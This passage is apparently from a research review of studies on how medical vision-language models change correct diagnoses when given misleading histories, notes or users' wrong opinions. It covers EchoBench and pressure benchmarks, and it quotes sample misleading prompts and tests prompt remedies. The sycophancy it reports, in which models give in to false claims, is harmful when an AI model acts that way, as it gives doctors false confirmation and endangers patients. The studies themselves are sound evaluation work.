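Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the switching by changing the instructions. For the 73 films that GPT-5.5 had first labeled correctly, they gave it the misleading prior reports and notes under three prompts. The original prompt was only a request for an answer. In the image-first prompt, they told the model that the current film was the primary evidence. In the conflict-aware prompt, they told it to prefer the film when the context disagreed.

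| Prompt | Switched, misleading prior report | Switched, misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 73 (54.8%) | 56 of 73 (76.7%) |
| Image-first | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Conflict-aware | 27 of 73 (37.0%) | 30 of 73 (41.1%) |

The image-first prompt made no clear difference. The conflict-aware prompt cut switching by 17.8 percentage points for prior reports (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 28.8) and by 35.6 points for notes (24.7 to 46.6), perhaps because it included instructions for handling the conflict between text and image that these cases presented. With notes, 30 switches remained, about twice the roughly 14 that guessing again might produce alone.

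The improvement is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs. The new prompt prevented 13 switches with prior reports and 26 with notes. When Lee and colleagues reran the original prompt, 5 of the 73 answers with prior reports and 8 of those with notes differed from the first run, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model behind the same name.

Lee and colleagues didn't rerun the true notes with the conflict-aware prompt, so the pilot doesn't show whether the prompt also reduces the benefit of true notes. A model that followed the prompt by ignoring all text would switch less often after false notes, but it would also lose the 40 points that GPT-5.5 gained from true notes. A useful prompt would reduce switches after false notes and keep most of that gain, but nobody has yet shown that a prompt can do both.

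Such a prompt also works only if the model can tell that the X-ray and the text disagree. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, tested this with four older open-weight models. They paired normal chest X-rays with abnormal reports and the reverse, and asked whether the X-ray supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of the models answered that the X-ray contradicted the report. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of the mismatched pairs, and the two LLaVA models often failed to give a usable answer.

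Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the models had detected the conflict without reporting it. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers could tell matched from mismatched pairs only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.65. When they removed the "inconclusive" option for one model, InternVL2-8B, it labeled 3.0% of the pairs of normal films and abnormal reports contradictory, compared with 1.3% of matched pairs. They conclude that the models were uncertain rather than failing to report a contradiction they had detected. Instructing models like these to prefer the film in a conflict would do little, because they mostly don't detect the conflict. GPT-5.5's response to the conflict-aware prompt suggests that it can detect at least some conflicts, unless it discounted all the text.

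## True histories that help and mislead

A conflict-aware prompt helps little when the history is true. A boy with a bone tumor may also have hurt his leg yesterday, and a note that mentions only the injury is accurate but suggests the wrong diagnosis.

### A recent injury and a bone tumor

*Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* (Shi and Tong, 2026) describes such a boy. The study included 42 patients from a hospital in Xi'an, China, all with biopsy-proven bone tumors or similar lesions. Small hospitals in the region often consult specialists by sending phone pictures of a screen, so to imitate this, a specialist photographed X-ray, CT and MRI images on a monitor with a handheld smartphone, without removing the glare.

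Shi and Tong tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, in a compressed version that runs on a laptop. They gave it the photographs, the location of the lesion, the patient's age and sex, and a brief history that mentioned any injury, and asked it to describe the images and list its three most likely diagnoses. The paper's "four models" are four set-ups of this one model. Shi and Tong told it that it was either a radiologist or an orthopedic oncologist, and ran each role with and without passages retrieved from a radiology textbook and a cancer guideline.

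The model did poorly in every set-up. Its first diagnosis was right for 12 of the 42 patients in the radiologist role and 8 in the oncologist role. Those numbers fell to 6 and 7 when it also had the retrieved passages.

Shi and Tong count five patients with a recent injury and discuss four of them. For these four, the model almost always ranked a fracture or another injury first, and most of its second and third answers were also injuries.

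The 15-year-old boy had injured his right thigh a day earlier. He had osteosarcoma, a malignant bone tumor, and the bone had broken where the tumor had weakened it. His MRI showed a soft-tissue mass measuring 7.3 × 3.9 × 12.9 cm. In the radiologist role, the model diagnosed a greenstick fracture (a partial break typical of children) and a separation at the growth plate. When given the retrieved passages, it diagnosed a fracture through the growth plate and described the mass as swelling and bleeding in the bone marrow.

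Results were better with the oncologist role, but the paper is inconsistent about how much better. A table lists the role as correctly identifying osteosarcoma with a fracture. According to the discussion, it only kept a tumor on the list of possible diagnoses, mainly because of the boy's age, and still missed the mass. The boy did have a fracture, so that answer was correct, but using the injury to explain everything was a dangerous error.

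### What four patients can show

Shi and Tong infer that the history caused the errors, but they never ran the same images without the injury in the history. The model might have missed these tumors anyway. Even in its best set-up it was wrong on 30 of the 42 patients, so there is about a one-in-four chance that it would be wrong on all of four patients picked at random. The kind of error is better evidence than the number, because the wrong answers matched what the history suggested. It would help to know how often the model also suggested a fracture for patients with no injury.

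The closest thing to a control is six other osteosarcoma patients, all males aged 10 to 20 with a tumor in the thigh or shin bone. The model did very well on them in all four set-ups. The 15-year-old also fits this description, but he had an injury, so the injury probably mattered. However, his images presumably showed the fracture too, and a fracture can suggest an accident even if the text doesn't mention one.

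Four patients are also too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. Even if the model had put an injury first for all four in every set-up, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 40% to 100%. Running each patient in four set-ups doesn't narrow the interval much.

A larger problem is that every patient in the study had a tumor or a tumor-like condition. Most teenagers with a recent leg injury have neither, and a model that answered "fracture" would usually be right about them. Because the study includes only patients whose injury distracted from the main diagnosis, it can't show how often a history of injury misleads a model and how often it helps.

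The same problem affects the results on age. For five patients with benign lesions, most of them middle-aged or older, the model nearly always listed metastasis, cancer that has spread from elsewhere, as its first diagnosis. Shi and Tong had excluded patients with metastases because metastases are so common, so this answer could never be right. But the exclusion doesn't excuse the model's errors in describing the images. In a 47-year-old woman with a harmless cyst, it reported a nonexistent Codman triangle, a sign of an aggressive bone lesion.

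The model may have relied more on the text because the photographs were poor, as a sensible reader would, but Shi and Tong had no clean images for comparison.

Shi and Tong ran the same images and history with and without the retrieved passages. In the radiologist role, the passages turned seven correct first diagnoses wrong and corrected one. One patient, a six-year-old girl, had a benign bone cyst and five days of unexplained pain. Without the passages, the model's output suggested benign lesions. With them, it described five days of pain as consistent with a bone infection. Shi and Tong give a P value of .03 for the overall drop, but an exact test on the eight changed cases gives .07. They also ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, so a few answers might have changed on a second run with the same input.

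### The same images with and without a history

Unlike the bone tumor study, an older experiment compared a model's diagnoses with and without the clinical history. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 206 images from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, first alone and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It diagnosed 17 correctly from the image alone and 60 with the history.

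Five of the 17 correct diagnoses (29%) became wrong. In one case, GPT-4V recognized a dislocated shoulder from the X-ray alone. Given the same X-ray and told, accurately, that the 58-year-old patient had shoulder pain, it instead diagnosed rotator cuff impingement, a pinched tendon that is a common cause of such pain. Chance may explain some of these changes, because GPT-4V's accuracy on 20 images fell by up to 30% when the group repeated identical requests weeks later.

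In 47 other cases, adding the history changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one. Huppertz and colleagues gave GPT-4V the same 47 histories with normal images of the same kind, and the model called only 4 of the images normal. This suggests that many of the 47 improvements came from the history rather than a better reading of the image. But the group didn't test the normal images without a history, and the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" may itself lead a model to name a disease whatever the image shows.

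The same department later tested seven newer models in the study by von der Stück and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0% with the history. The 180 images were 60 X-rays, 60 CT images and 60 MRI images, each chosen to show the decisive finding. Two radiologists also checked every answer for hallucinations, which were findings absent from the image or mistakes about the type of scan or body part. The table shows five of the models:

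| Model | Correct, image alone | Correct, with history | Hallucination, image alone | Hallucination, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22.2% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 32.8% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12.2% | 26.7% | 83.9% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 2.2% | 18.9% | 82.2% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA | 5.6% | 10.6% | 86.1% | 78.9% |

Across all seven models, the share of answers with invented findings fell from 81.4% without the history to 67.4% with it. GPT-4V had shown the same pattern, with 142 invented findings without the history and 116 with it.

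The history may have reduced invented findings without helping the models detect more in the images. A model that guesses a blood clot in the lung because the patient is short of breath will probably go on to describe the usual sign of a clot. If the guess is right, the sign is there, and the description counts as accurate even if the model never detected it. With the history, 168 more answers had the right diagnosis and 177 more had no invented findings, which fits this explanation, though the paper doesn't show whether these were mostly the same answers.

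The two prompts had other differences besides the history. The longer one named the type of scan, which makes some mistakes less likely, and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis.

### How much the history supplies by itself

LLaVA-Med went from 4 correct diagnoses to 34 in the Aachen test. It could barely read the images, so most of the improvement probably came from the text. Neither Aachen study checked this by testing the histories without images.

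*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult brain and spine cases from a public teaching collection, includes a test with the history alone. Its main results cover 191 cases. Several models averaged 0.26 out of 1 for diagnosis from the history alone and 0.42 with the history and all the images, so they reached about 60% of the score with both without seeing any images. In another version, where the models chose which scans to request, they scored 0.39 with the scans alone and 0.58 when each scan came with an expert's written findings. Better reading of the images would evidently have improved their diagnoses.

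The benefit depends heavily on who wrote the history. In *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*, Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues (2026) used 138 picture cases from a medical textbook, including skin photographs and heart tracings. Adding a brief history raised GPT-5's accuracy from 50.7% to 80.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39.9% to 72.5%. But textbook histories help students reach the answer, and the models may have met these cases in training.

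Ordinary hospital requests helped much less in the chest X-ray benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Adding the patient's true indication raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered it slightly for two of the ten models. The average gain was about 6 points, even though true indications also turned 31.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. A model with average figures would start with about 57 of the 240 films right, lose about 18 of those, gain about 33 others and finish with 72. Some of these changes are due to guessing.

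A true history can also improve a model's reporting of some diseases and worsen its reporting of others. In *CCD*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-Med write chest X-ray reports with and without the true indication. They scored each finding from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalizes both missed and false findings. The indication raised the score for an enlarged heart from 7.5 to 14.4 but lowered it for pleural effusion from 54.2 to 48.4 and for atelectasis from 43.1 to 37.5. They suggest this is because histories often mention heart disease, while the other two findings require close attention to the image. LLaVA-Med is an old and weak model, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

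### When a radiologist has already described the image

A history seems to add less when the model doesn't have to read the image itself. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models radiologists' written findings for 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. The models first had only these findings and basic patient details. The researchers then added the main complaint or history, and finally key laboratory results.

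In liver disease, all three models improved by 7 to 8 points between the first stage and the last, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 68.3% to 76.2%. In lung disease, GPT-4o fell from 73.9% to 69.6% with the complaint and was at 71.7% with the laboratory results. In breast disease, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 67.6% to 65.7%. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

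Histories may still help despite these results, because a study with about 100 patients per organ could easily miss a real gain of 8 points. The radiologists probably knew the history when they wrote their findings, so the text may already have included some of its benefit. The lung cases were also a weak test, because 66 of the 92 patients had the same cancer, adenocarcinoma. Always answering adenocarcinoma would have scored 71.7%, and GPT-4o did about as well while getting none of the 24 benign cases right.

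### Withholding the history

Withholding the history would prevent the errors it causes but also remove the gains. For GPT-4V in Aachen, it would have saved 5 correct diagnoses and lost 47. That comparison overstates the benefit of the history, because most of the images showed disease. In a clinic where many patients with the same complaints have normal images, GPT-4V's tendency to find a disease that fits the complaint would cause many false alarms.

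A hospital could instead have the model read each image twice, first without the history and then with it, and show the doctor both answers. The doctor would know when the history had changed the diagnosis, but would still have to look at the image to decide which answer was right. Always trusting the first answer would have the same effect as withholding the history. Two readings would have helped the 15-year-old only if the model could find his tumor without being told about the injury, and Shi and Tong didn't test that.

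## Wrong opinions from patients, students and physicians

Doctors, patients and students may include an opinion in their question even when they leave out the clinical history. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat such an opinion when it is wrong. They took 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis from a larger medical benchmark, each with one image and two to five options. More than 600 of the images are MRI scans, 358 are CT scans and 270 are X-rays. The rest include photographs of the retina, close-ups of skin and microscope slides.

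They added a sentence to each question in favor of one wrong option. They prepared 90 of these sentences, ten for each of nine ways of arriving at a wrong opinion. Three of the ways are typical of patients, three of physicians and three of medical students. The table quotes a few words from one sentence of each kind, with X for the wrong option, and gives the percentage of answers that were X. The column for all models is a simple average of the 24 tested.

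| Speaker and basis of the opinion | Words from one prompt | All models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, web search | "When I searched for cases like mine on WebMD" | 76.2 | 40.7 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Patient, friend or relative | "My cousin went through a similar case last year" | 68.1 | 37.8 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
| Patient, well-known hospital | "At Johns Hopkins Hospital, the radiologist I saw explained" | 74.7 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
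| Physician, own experience | "this is X beyond any reasonable doubt" | 75.3 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 |
| Physician, recent cases | "similar cases under my care were repeatedly categorized as X" | 73.6 | 45.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Physician, colleagues' agreement | "the group consensus pointed toward X" | 72.5 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Student, textbook | "nearly identical cases being classified as X" | 73.9 | 48.5 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
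| Student, senior doctor | "the chief of radiology repeatedly taught" | 75.2 | 53.6 | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Student, remembered case | "I worked on a case that looked very similar" | 71.5 | 36.1 | 52.3 | 54.5 |

Across all nine kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 45.98% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight commercial models, and GPT-4.1 did so 59.15% of the time. Rates varied widely among the four medical models. MedDr's was 58.48% and RadFM's was 77.15%, while LLaVA-Med and Qilin-Med-VL-Chat both exceeded 95%.

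Newer models have since superseded all of these. On one measure in *KlinikeBench* (2026), a set of 333 clinical tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 7.5%, compared with 29.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't show whether the newer models give in less often to wrong opinions. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 read the images better than the older GPT-5.4 but corrected fewer false premises.

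### Answers the model would have given anyway

Yuan and colleagues calculate their sycophancy rates by counting every answer that matches the user's, and they include questions that the model gets wrong without any help. The rates therefore don't measure how often the model switches its answer to match the user's.

Take a model that gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right when nobody offers an opinion. If its 40 wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, about 13 of them will match whichever wrong option the user names. The model would have a sycophancy rate of 13% even if it ignored the user completely. If users always happened to name the wrong option that the model already favored, the rate would be 40%. With neutral accuracy $a$ and $k$ options, a model that ignores the user and spreads its errors evenly scores

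$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

The published totals give only a minimum for the switch rate, as with the false-premise questions of Jiang and colleagues. GPT-4.1 got 33.69% of the questions wrong without an opinion but gave the user's wrong answer on 59.15% when the user offered one, so it switched to a wrong answer on at least 38% of the questions it had answered correctly.

A likelier figure comes from assuming four options, evenly spread errors, and a model that gives in equally often whether or not it was right at first:

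| Model | Right without an opinion | Gave the user's wrong answer | Switch rate, minimum | Switch rate, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.69% | 45.98% | 5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 63.10% | 57.81% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.31% | 59.15% | 38% | 54% |
| LLaVA-Med | 32.75% | 98.75% | 96% | 98% |

By this estimate, GPT-4.1 switched to the user's answer on about 48% of all questions. This is consistent with a separate count by Yuan and colleagues, who found that 50.61% of its answers changed in any direction. The correction therefore lowers the rates for the commercial models somewhat, but the effect remains large.

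LLaVA-Med lost nearly all of its correct answers, but it had few to begin with, and many of those were probably guesses. The 24 models include DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released without image input. It scored 28.89% when the user gave no opinion and repeated the user's answer 95.17% of the time when the user suggested one, which is to be expected if it couldn't use the images.

The same problem affects one of the paper's explanations. Yuan and colleagues found that models with an opinion in the prompt did worst in the medical departments where they were least accurate, such as hematology, and best in neurosurgery. They suggest that weak knowledge makes a model easier to lead, which is plausible, but the measure would produce some of this pattern by itself. In the four-option example, a model that ignores the user has a sycophancy rate of 13% when its accuracy is 60%, and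 23% when its accuracy is 30%.

GPT-4.1 gave the user's wrong answer on 73.46% of X-rays, 52.89% of CT images and 39.00% of standard MRI images, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on between 40% and 44% of each type. Yuan and colleagues don't report each model's accuracy on neutral questions by type of image, so GPT-4.1's figure for X-rays may be high partly because it reads them poorly.

The choice of prompts raises the rates too. Yuan and colleagues started with sentences written by hand, had language models write more, and kept those that got models to agree in preliminary trials. This is reasonable for a stress test, which is meant to find weaknesses. But GPT-4.1's rate of 59.15% is for sentences already known to work on some model, and an ordinary user's wrong remark would probably get it to agree less often. The selection also makes the nine kinds harder to compare, because it removed the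 weakest sentences from each.

### Whether authority matters most

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to authority, and they point to patients' web searches, confident physicians and students who quote a senior doctor. Those three kinds of opinion have the highest averages across the 24 models, but the patient who cites a well-known hospital is only half a point behind the student. A web search, which has the highest average, is also an odd example of authority. Averages grouped by speaker are nearly the same, at 73.0% for patients, 73.8% for physicians and 73.5% for students.

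The averages don't show that weak and strong models responded in opposite ways to the confident physician. LLaVA-1.5, an older open-weight model, gave in to the confident physician 67.29% of the time and to the other eight kinds between 48% and 57% of the time. GPT-4o gave in least often to the confident physician (46.42%) and most often to the patient who cited a well-known hospital (69.04%). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave in to the confident physician less often than to most of the other kinds.

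These three commercial models seem to be influenced more by the source a user cites than by the user's own standing. Citing famous hospitals and senior doctors influenced them a good deal, and citing cousins or half-remembered cases did so less. This deference to outside authority is fairly sensible, since a Johns Hopkins radiologist's opinion would be better evidence than a cousin's diagnosis if the user reported it accurately.

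Even this reading is uncertain, because the kinds of sentence differ in much more than authority. Some describe similar cases, and others make a claim about this image. Many don't identify the speaker. A sentence that cites Google Scholar counts as a patient's and one that cites a medical textbook counts as a student's, though a physician could have written either. With only ten sentences per kind, a few unusually persuasive ones could also shift a rate by several points.

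### The same words from different speakers

A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only its stated source. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance*, testing LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on questions about radiology images. They changed one clinical detail in each model's own reasoning so that it implied a different answer, then gave the text back to the model labelled as evidence, a senior radiologist's note, a medical student's note or the model's own earlier finding.

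LLaVA-Med followed the senior radiologist and the student about equally often. It adopted the implied answer less often when the text was labeled as its own, in 16.0% of cases instead of 34.3%. MedGemma treated the senior radiologist's note differently from the student's, but its rates across all four labels differed by only 4.4 points. An explicit instruction to trust the text had about twice that effect. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for large commercial ones.

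There is stronger evidence for an effect of the speaker's role in tests without images. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, used 500 medical questions and wrote one false claim for each, which a physician checked. They put the same claim to five open-weight language models as coming from a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician, and ran 1.2 million trials in all. The table shows how often the models endorsed the claim:

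| Claimed role | Claim in the opening question | Claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

After adjusting for differences among questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that the odds of a model giving in after a correct answer were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a student, and 1.23 times as high for a nurse. So a claimed role can matter even when everything else stays the same. The order doesn't follow professional standing, however. Models gave in to students more than to nurses, and when the wrong opinion was in the opening question, they gave in to students about as much as to physicians.

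The rates are also far below those in EchoBench, which several differences could explain. Ping and colleagues didn't limit their claims to ones that had worked in trials, the models wrote their own answers instead of picking a letter, and the models probably knew most of the answers. For the opening question, Ping and colleagues also counted only wrong answers that agreed with the false claim, and wrong answers were presumably less common than on hard images. In text, then, the role effect roughly doubled a small risk, and a physician's title wouldn't necessarily double a rate that is already near 50%.

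### Orders, threats and frightened patients

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a better measure, the share of a model's correct answers that changed under pressure. They first asked each question neutrally, kept only the questions that the model got right, and applied seven kinds of pressure. The 5,000 questions come from three public collections of medical images, one of which covers only pathology.

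The pressures that Guo and colleagues describe are much cruder than the opinions in EchoBench. An angry expert calls the answer "absolutely WRONG and completely unacceptable!", a superior threatens to end the model's career, and a terrified patient begs for a different diagnosis. Other messages claim that nobody else chose this answer, predict deaths and financial ruin, or suggest that the image file is damaged. Only one kind, called mimicry, names a particular wrong option, and it repeats that option over and over.

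In their abstract, Guo and colleagues name imitation and expert correction as the most effective triggers, but their main table supports only expert correction. Averaged over 16 models, expert correction changed 60.40% of correct answers, a superior's order changed 58.84%, and imitation changed the fewest, at 54.38%. The averages for all seven triggers lie within about six points, so the source of the pressure again made little difference overall. GPT-4o had the lowest average of any model at 36.36% and MedDr the highest at 75.12%, though the paper elsewhere reports 56.96% for GPT-4o.

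These rates are also inflated, here by the choice of questions. Guo and colleagues first measured how often several models changed their answers to each candidate question, then filled about 70% of each category with questions on which models had often switched. They also don't report how often models switch after a neutral follow-up such as "please answer again".

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, too. One question asks how many infarcts (areas of dead tissue) an image shows and offers "hematologic", "2", "four" and "yes". A model can rule out "hematologic" and "yes" without using the image, then guess right half the time.

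### Telling the model to ignore the user

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called VIPER, a set of instructions placed before the question. The model must first filter out criticism, emotional appeals and claims of authority, keeping only the medical question and its options. In the same reply, it must then answer as a medical expert, strictly from the image.

VIPER reduced switching by an average of 15.38 percentage points. A simpler instruction, to act as an independent medical AI that doesn't change its decisions under pressure, reduced it by 12.01 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut it by 8.06 points, and asking the model to list visual clues cut it by 7.64. Most of VIPER's benefit may therefore come from telling the model not to give in, with the filtering adding a little.

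Even with VIPER, the models kept only 40.58% of their correct answers on average, with results ranging from about 21% for LLaVA-13B to 94.71% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These results also rest on few questions. The percentages are consistent with 35 questions for GPT-4o and 56 for Claude 3 Opus, each asked under all seven pressures. VIPER protected least against mimicry, in which the user names a wrong diagnosis. This is the most ordinary of the seven situations, yet models kept only 21.2% of their correct answers in it, compared with 63.2% when the user predicted ruin.

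Simple instructions worked better against the politer opinions in EchoBench. Yuan and colleagues tried a warning to check every claim against the image, the same task with one example of a model wrongly agreeing, and a version that added an example of a model rightly disagreeing.

| Remedy | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 57.8% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
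| Warning | 35.4% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 97.8% |
| One example | 36.0% | 39.0% | 29.9% | 96.5% |
| Two examples | 33.7% | 37.1% | 28.5% | 96.1% |

These figures include answers that would have matched the user's anyway, an expected 11% for GPT-4.1. Subtracting those leaves a fall from about 48% to 22%, so the two examples removed roughly half of the user's influence. The examples reuse two of the 90 test sentences, which may have made them look more effective than they would be with new wording. But the warning, which contains no examples, worked almost as well. LLaVA-Med barely improved.

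Yuan and colleagues report that none of the remedies lowered accuracy when the user offered no opinion. But neither they nor Guo and colleagues tested their remedies on correct opinions, and Lee and colleagues didn't test their conflict-aware prompt on the true notes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a model restricted to its own reading of the image may hold on to a mistake.

Yuan and colleagues did test correct opinions without the remedies. When a model had answered wrongly and the user then supplied the right answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted it 91.19% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 17.42%. GPT-4.1 corrected itself more often, 39.94% of the time, when the user doubted its answer without suggesting another. It had adopted more than half of the wrong opinions that came with the question, so a model that often follows a user's wrong suggestions will not necessarily accept a correct one.

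## Expert authority and stated certainty

The opinions in EchoBench differed in authority, certainty and supporting reasons at once, and every question came with an image. *Cognitively Biased Prompt Effects on Large Language Model Accuracy for Radiology Board-style Examination Questions* (Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with and without images. The study tested ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 400 questions in the style of the American Board of Radiology exam. Half the questions had an image, and each had one correct option and three wrong ones.

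Each model answered every question under a neutral prompt and three misleading ones. The authority prompt added a confident, expert-like statement, the complexity prompt suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and the anchoring prompt introduced a striking but misleading fact. The accuracies in the table come from *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The last two columns, calculated from these accuracies, show the smallest share of correct answers that the models could have lost.

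| Prompt | Text questions right | Image questions right | Correct answers lost, text | Correct answers lost, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% | | |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% | 25% | 75% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% | 12% | 75% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% | 5% | 67% |

### Scores below chance

A model that guessed at random among four options, without using the image, would get about 50 of the 200 image questions right. With the authority prompt, the ten models averaged 29. A single guesser's score would typically vary by about 6 from one attempt to the next, so a score of 29 would be very unlikely for one guesser and even less likely as the average of ten.

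A model that guessed at random would still score 25%, so for it to score lower, something has to make it avoid the right option. If the authority prompt steered some answers to a wrong option and reduced the rest to guesses, it would have to steer 42% of the answers to bring accuracy down to 14.6%. If the rest stayed as accurate as under the neutral prompt, it would have to steer 75%.

A model can also score below chance by declining to answer, so accuracy alone doesn't prove that the models chose the answer suggested in the prompt. They probably did, though, since GPT-4V mostly chose the fictional colleague's answer in Buckley et al.'s test.

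### Why image questions suffered more

According to RSNA, the larger fall on image questions suggests that misleading language may override visual information. But the image questions were also harder for the models, and a reader who is less sure should give more weight to an expert.

The difference in difficulty could produce a large gap even in a model that weighed text and images fairly. If a model's errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, the odds favoring the right option over any particular wrong one are about 17 to 1 for an average text question, but only 4.4 to 1 for an average image question. If an expert who is right 80% of the time then names a wrong option, this multiplies the odds in favor of that option by 12, which is enough to overturn the average image answer but not the average text answer.

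This explanation works less well for the complexity prompt. A hint that sophisticated answers are preferable is hardly evidence about an image, yet on image questions it did almost exactly as much damage as the expert's statement. On text questions it did about half as much. The models apparently responded to the hint in a less sensible way than by weighing an expert's opinion against their own reading.

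A good test would use text questions that the models find as hard as the images. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) came close, with 1,365 questions about MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners. Without answer options, GPT-5.4 got 60.3% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.1%, similar to the 59.5% on Dietrich's image questions. When Radau added a plausible wrong answer, introduced by "I think the answer is", and asked whether the model agreed, overall accuracy rose for every model tested.

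Radau attributes this mainly to the wrong answer acting as a clue. It helps a model that was given no options by showing what kind of answer is expected. The user also sounded unsure and claimed no expertise. So hard questions don't automatically make a model easy to mislead, but the result doesn't show how a confident expert would have affected the same answers.

The reasoning models in Dietrich's test were more accurate overall, and the misleading prompts hurt the other models disproportionately on image questions. Dietrich suggests that training rewards models for going along with confident phrasing, so they learn to treat an authoritative tone as a sign of correctness. This is plausible, but other explanations could account for the same accuracy scores.

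### An audit and a warning

Dietrich and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a bias audit, they told the model to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before choosing an answer. In the second, a one-example warning, they showed it a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer and told it to avoid the same error.

The audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. The warning raised it by 4.0 and 24.9 points. If these gains are averages over the three misleading prompts, the results were roughly as follows:

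| Condition | Text questions right | Below neutral | Image questions right | Below neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 84.8% | | 59.5% | |
| Misleading prompts, no remedy | 72.9% | 11.9 points | 16.5% | 43.0 points |
| With the bias audit | 78.5% | 6.3 points | 32.3% | 27.2 points |
| With the one-example warning | 76.9% | 7.9 points | 41.4% | 18.1 points |

On image questions, the warning recovered more than half of the loss and the audit recovered a little over a third. The audit may be weaker there because the model has to find the misleading cue by itself, which is difficult if it can't read the image well enough to detect that the cue conflicts with it.

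Part of the gain could come from elimination. The expert's answer is wrong in this test, so a model that rules it out and guesses among the other three options will get 33% right. The models scored 41.4% with the warning, so they probably also read some images correctly. Ruling out the expert's answer would hurt accuracy with a competent radiologist, who is usually right.

### A specialist's opinion in dental radiology

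Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, also compared image and text cases, in the branch of radiology that covers the teeth, jaws and face. They prepared 100 cases of each kind in Turkish and entered them by hand into the public websites of five models, with reasoning modes off. Each model had to name the single most likely diagnosis, without a list of options, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

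Each case had a neutral version and two misleading versions that suggested the same wrong diagnosis. One misleading version included an anonymous remark, "This finding is thought to be associated with", followed by the diagnosis. The other included a statement by an oral and maxillofacial radiologist that the finding was consistent with that diagnosis. Two specialists had agreed beforehand that each wrong diagnosis was plausible.

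The first three numeric columns show accuracy. The last two show the share of correct answers that changed to the suggested diagnosis, adjusted to weight image and text cases equally.

| Model | Neutral | Anonymous remark | Radiologist's opinion | Switched, remark | Switched, radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% | 25.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 19.4% | 51.3% |
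| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% | 14.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 12.3% | 28.3% |

On average, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.8% with the remark and to 35.5% with the radiologist's opinion. Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a suggestion, but the radiologist's opinion reduced its accuracy the most.

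Luck inflates these switch rates less than those from multiple-choice tests, because a model rarely guesses a diagnosis correctly without a list of options. Geduk and colleagues ran each version only once, so some answers would have changed even without the suggestion. But they counted only changes to the suggested diagnosis, and few random changes would produce that diagnosis.

The models also adopted the radiologist's incorrect diagnosis in many cases they had first got wrong themselves, from 36.8% of such cases for Grok 4 to 65.6% for Gemini 3. A switch rate excludes these cases, but they matter to a doctor who wants a second opinion because the model's agreement looks like independent support for the mistake.

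#### How much the title adds
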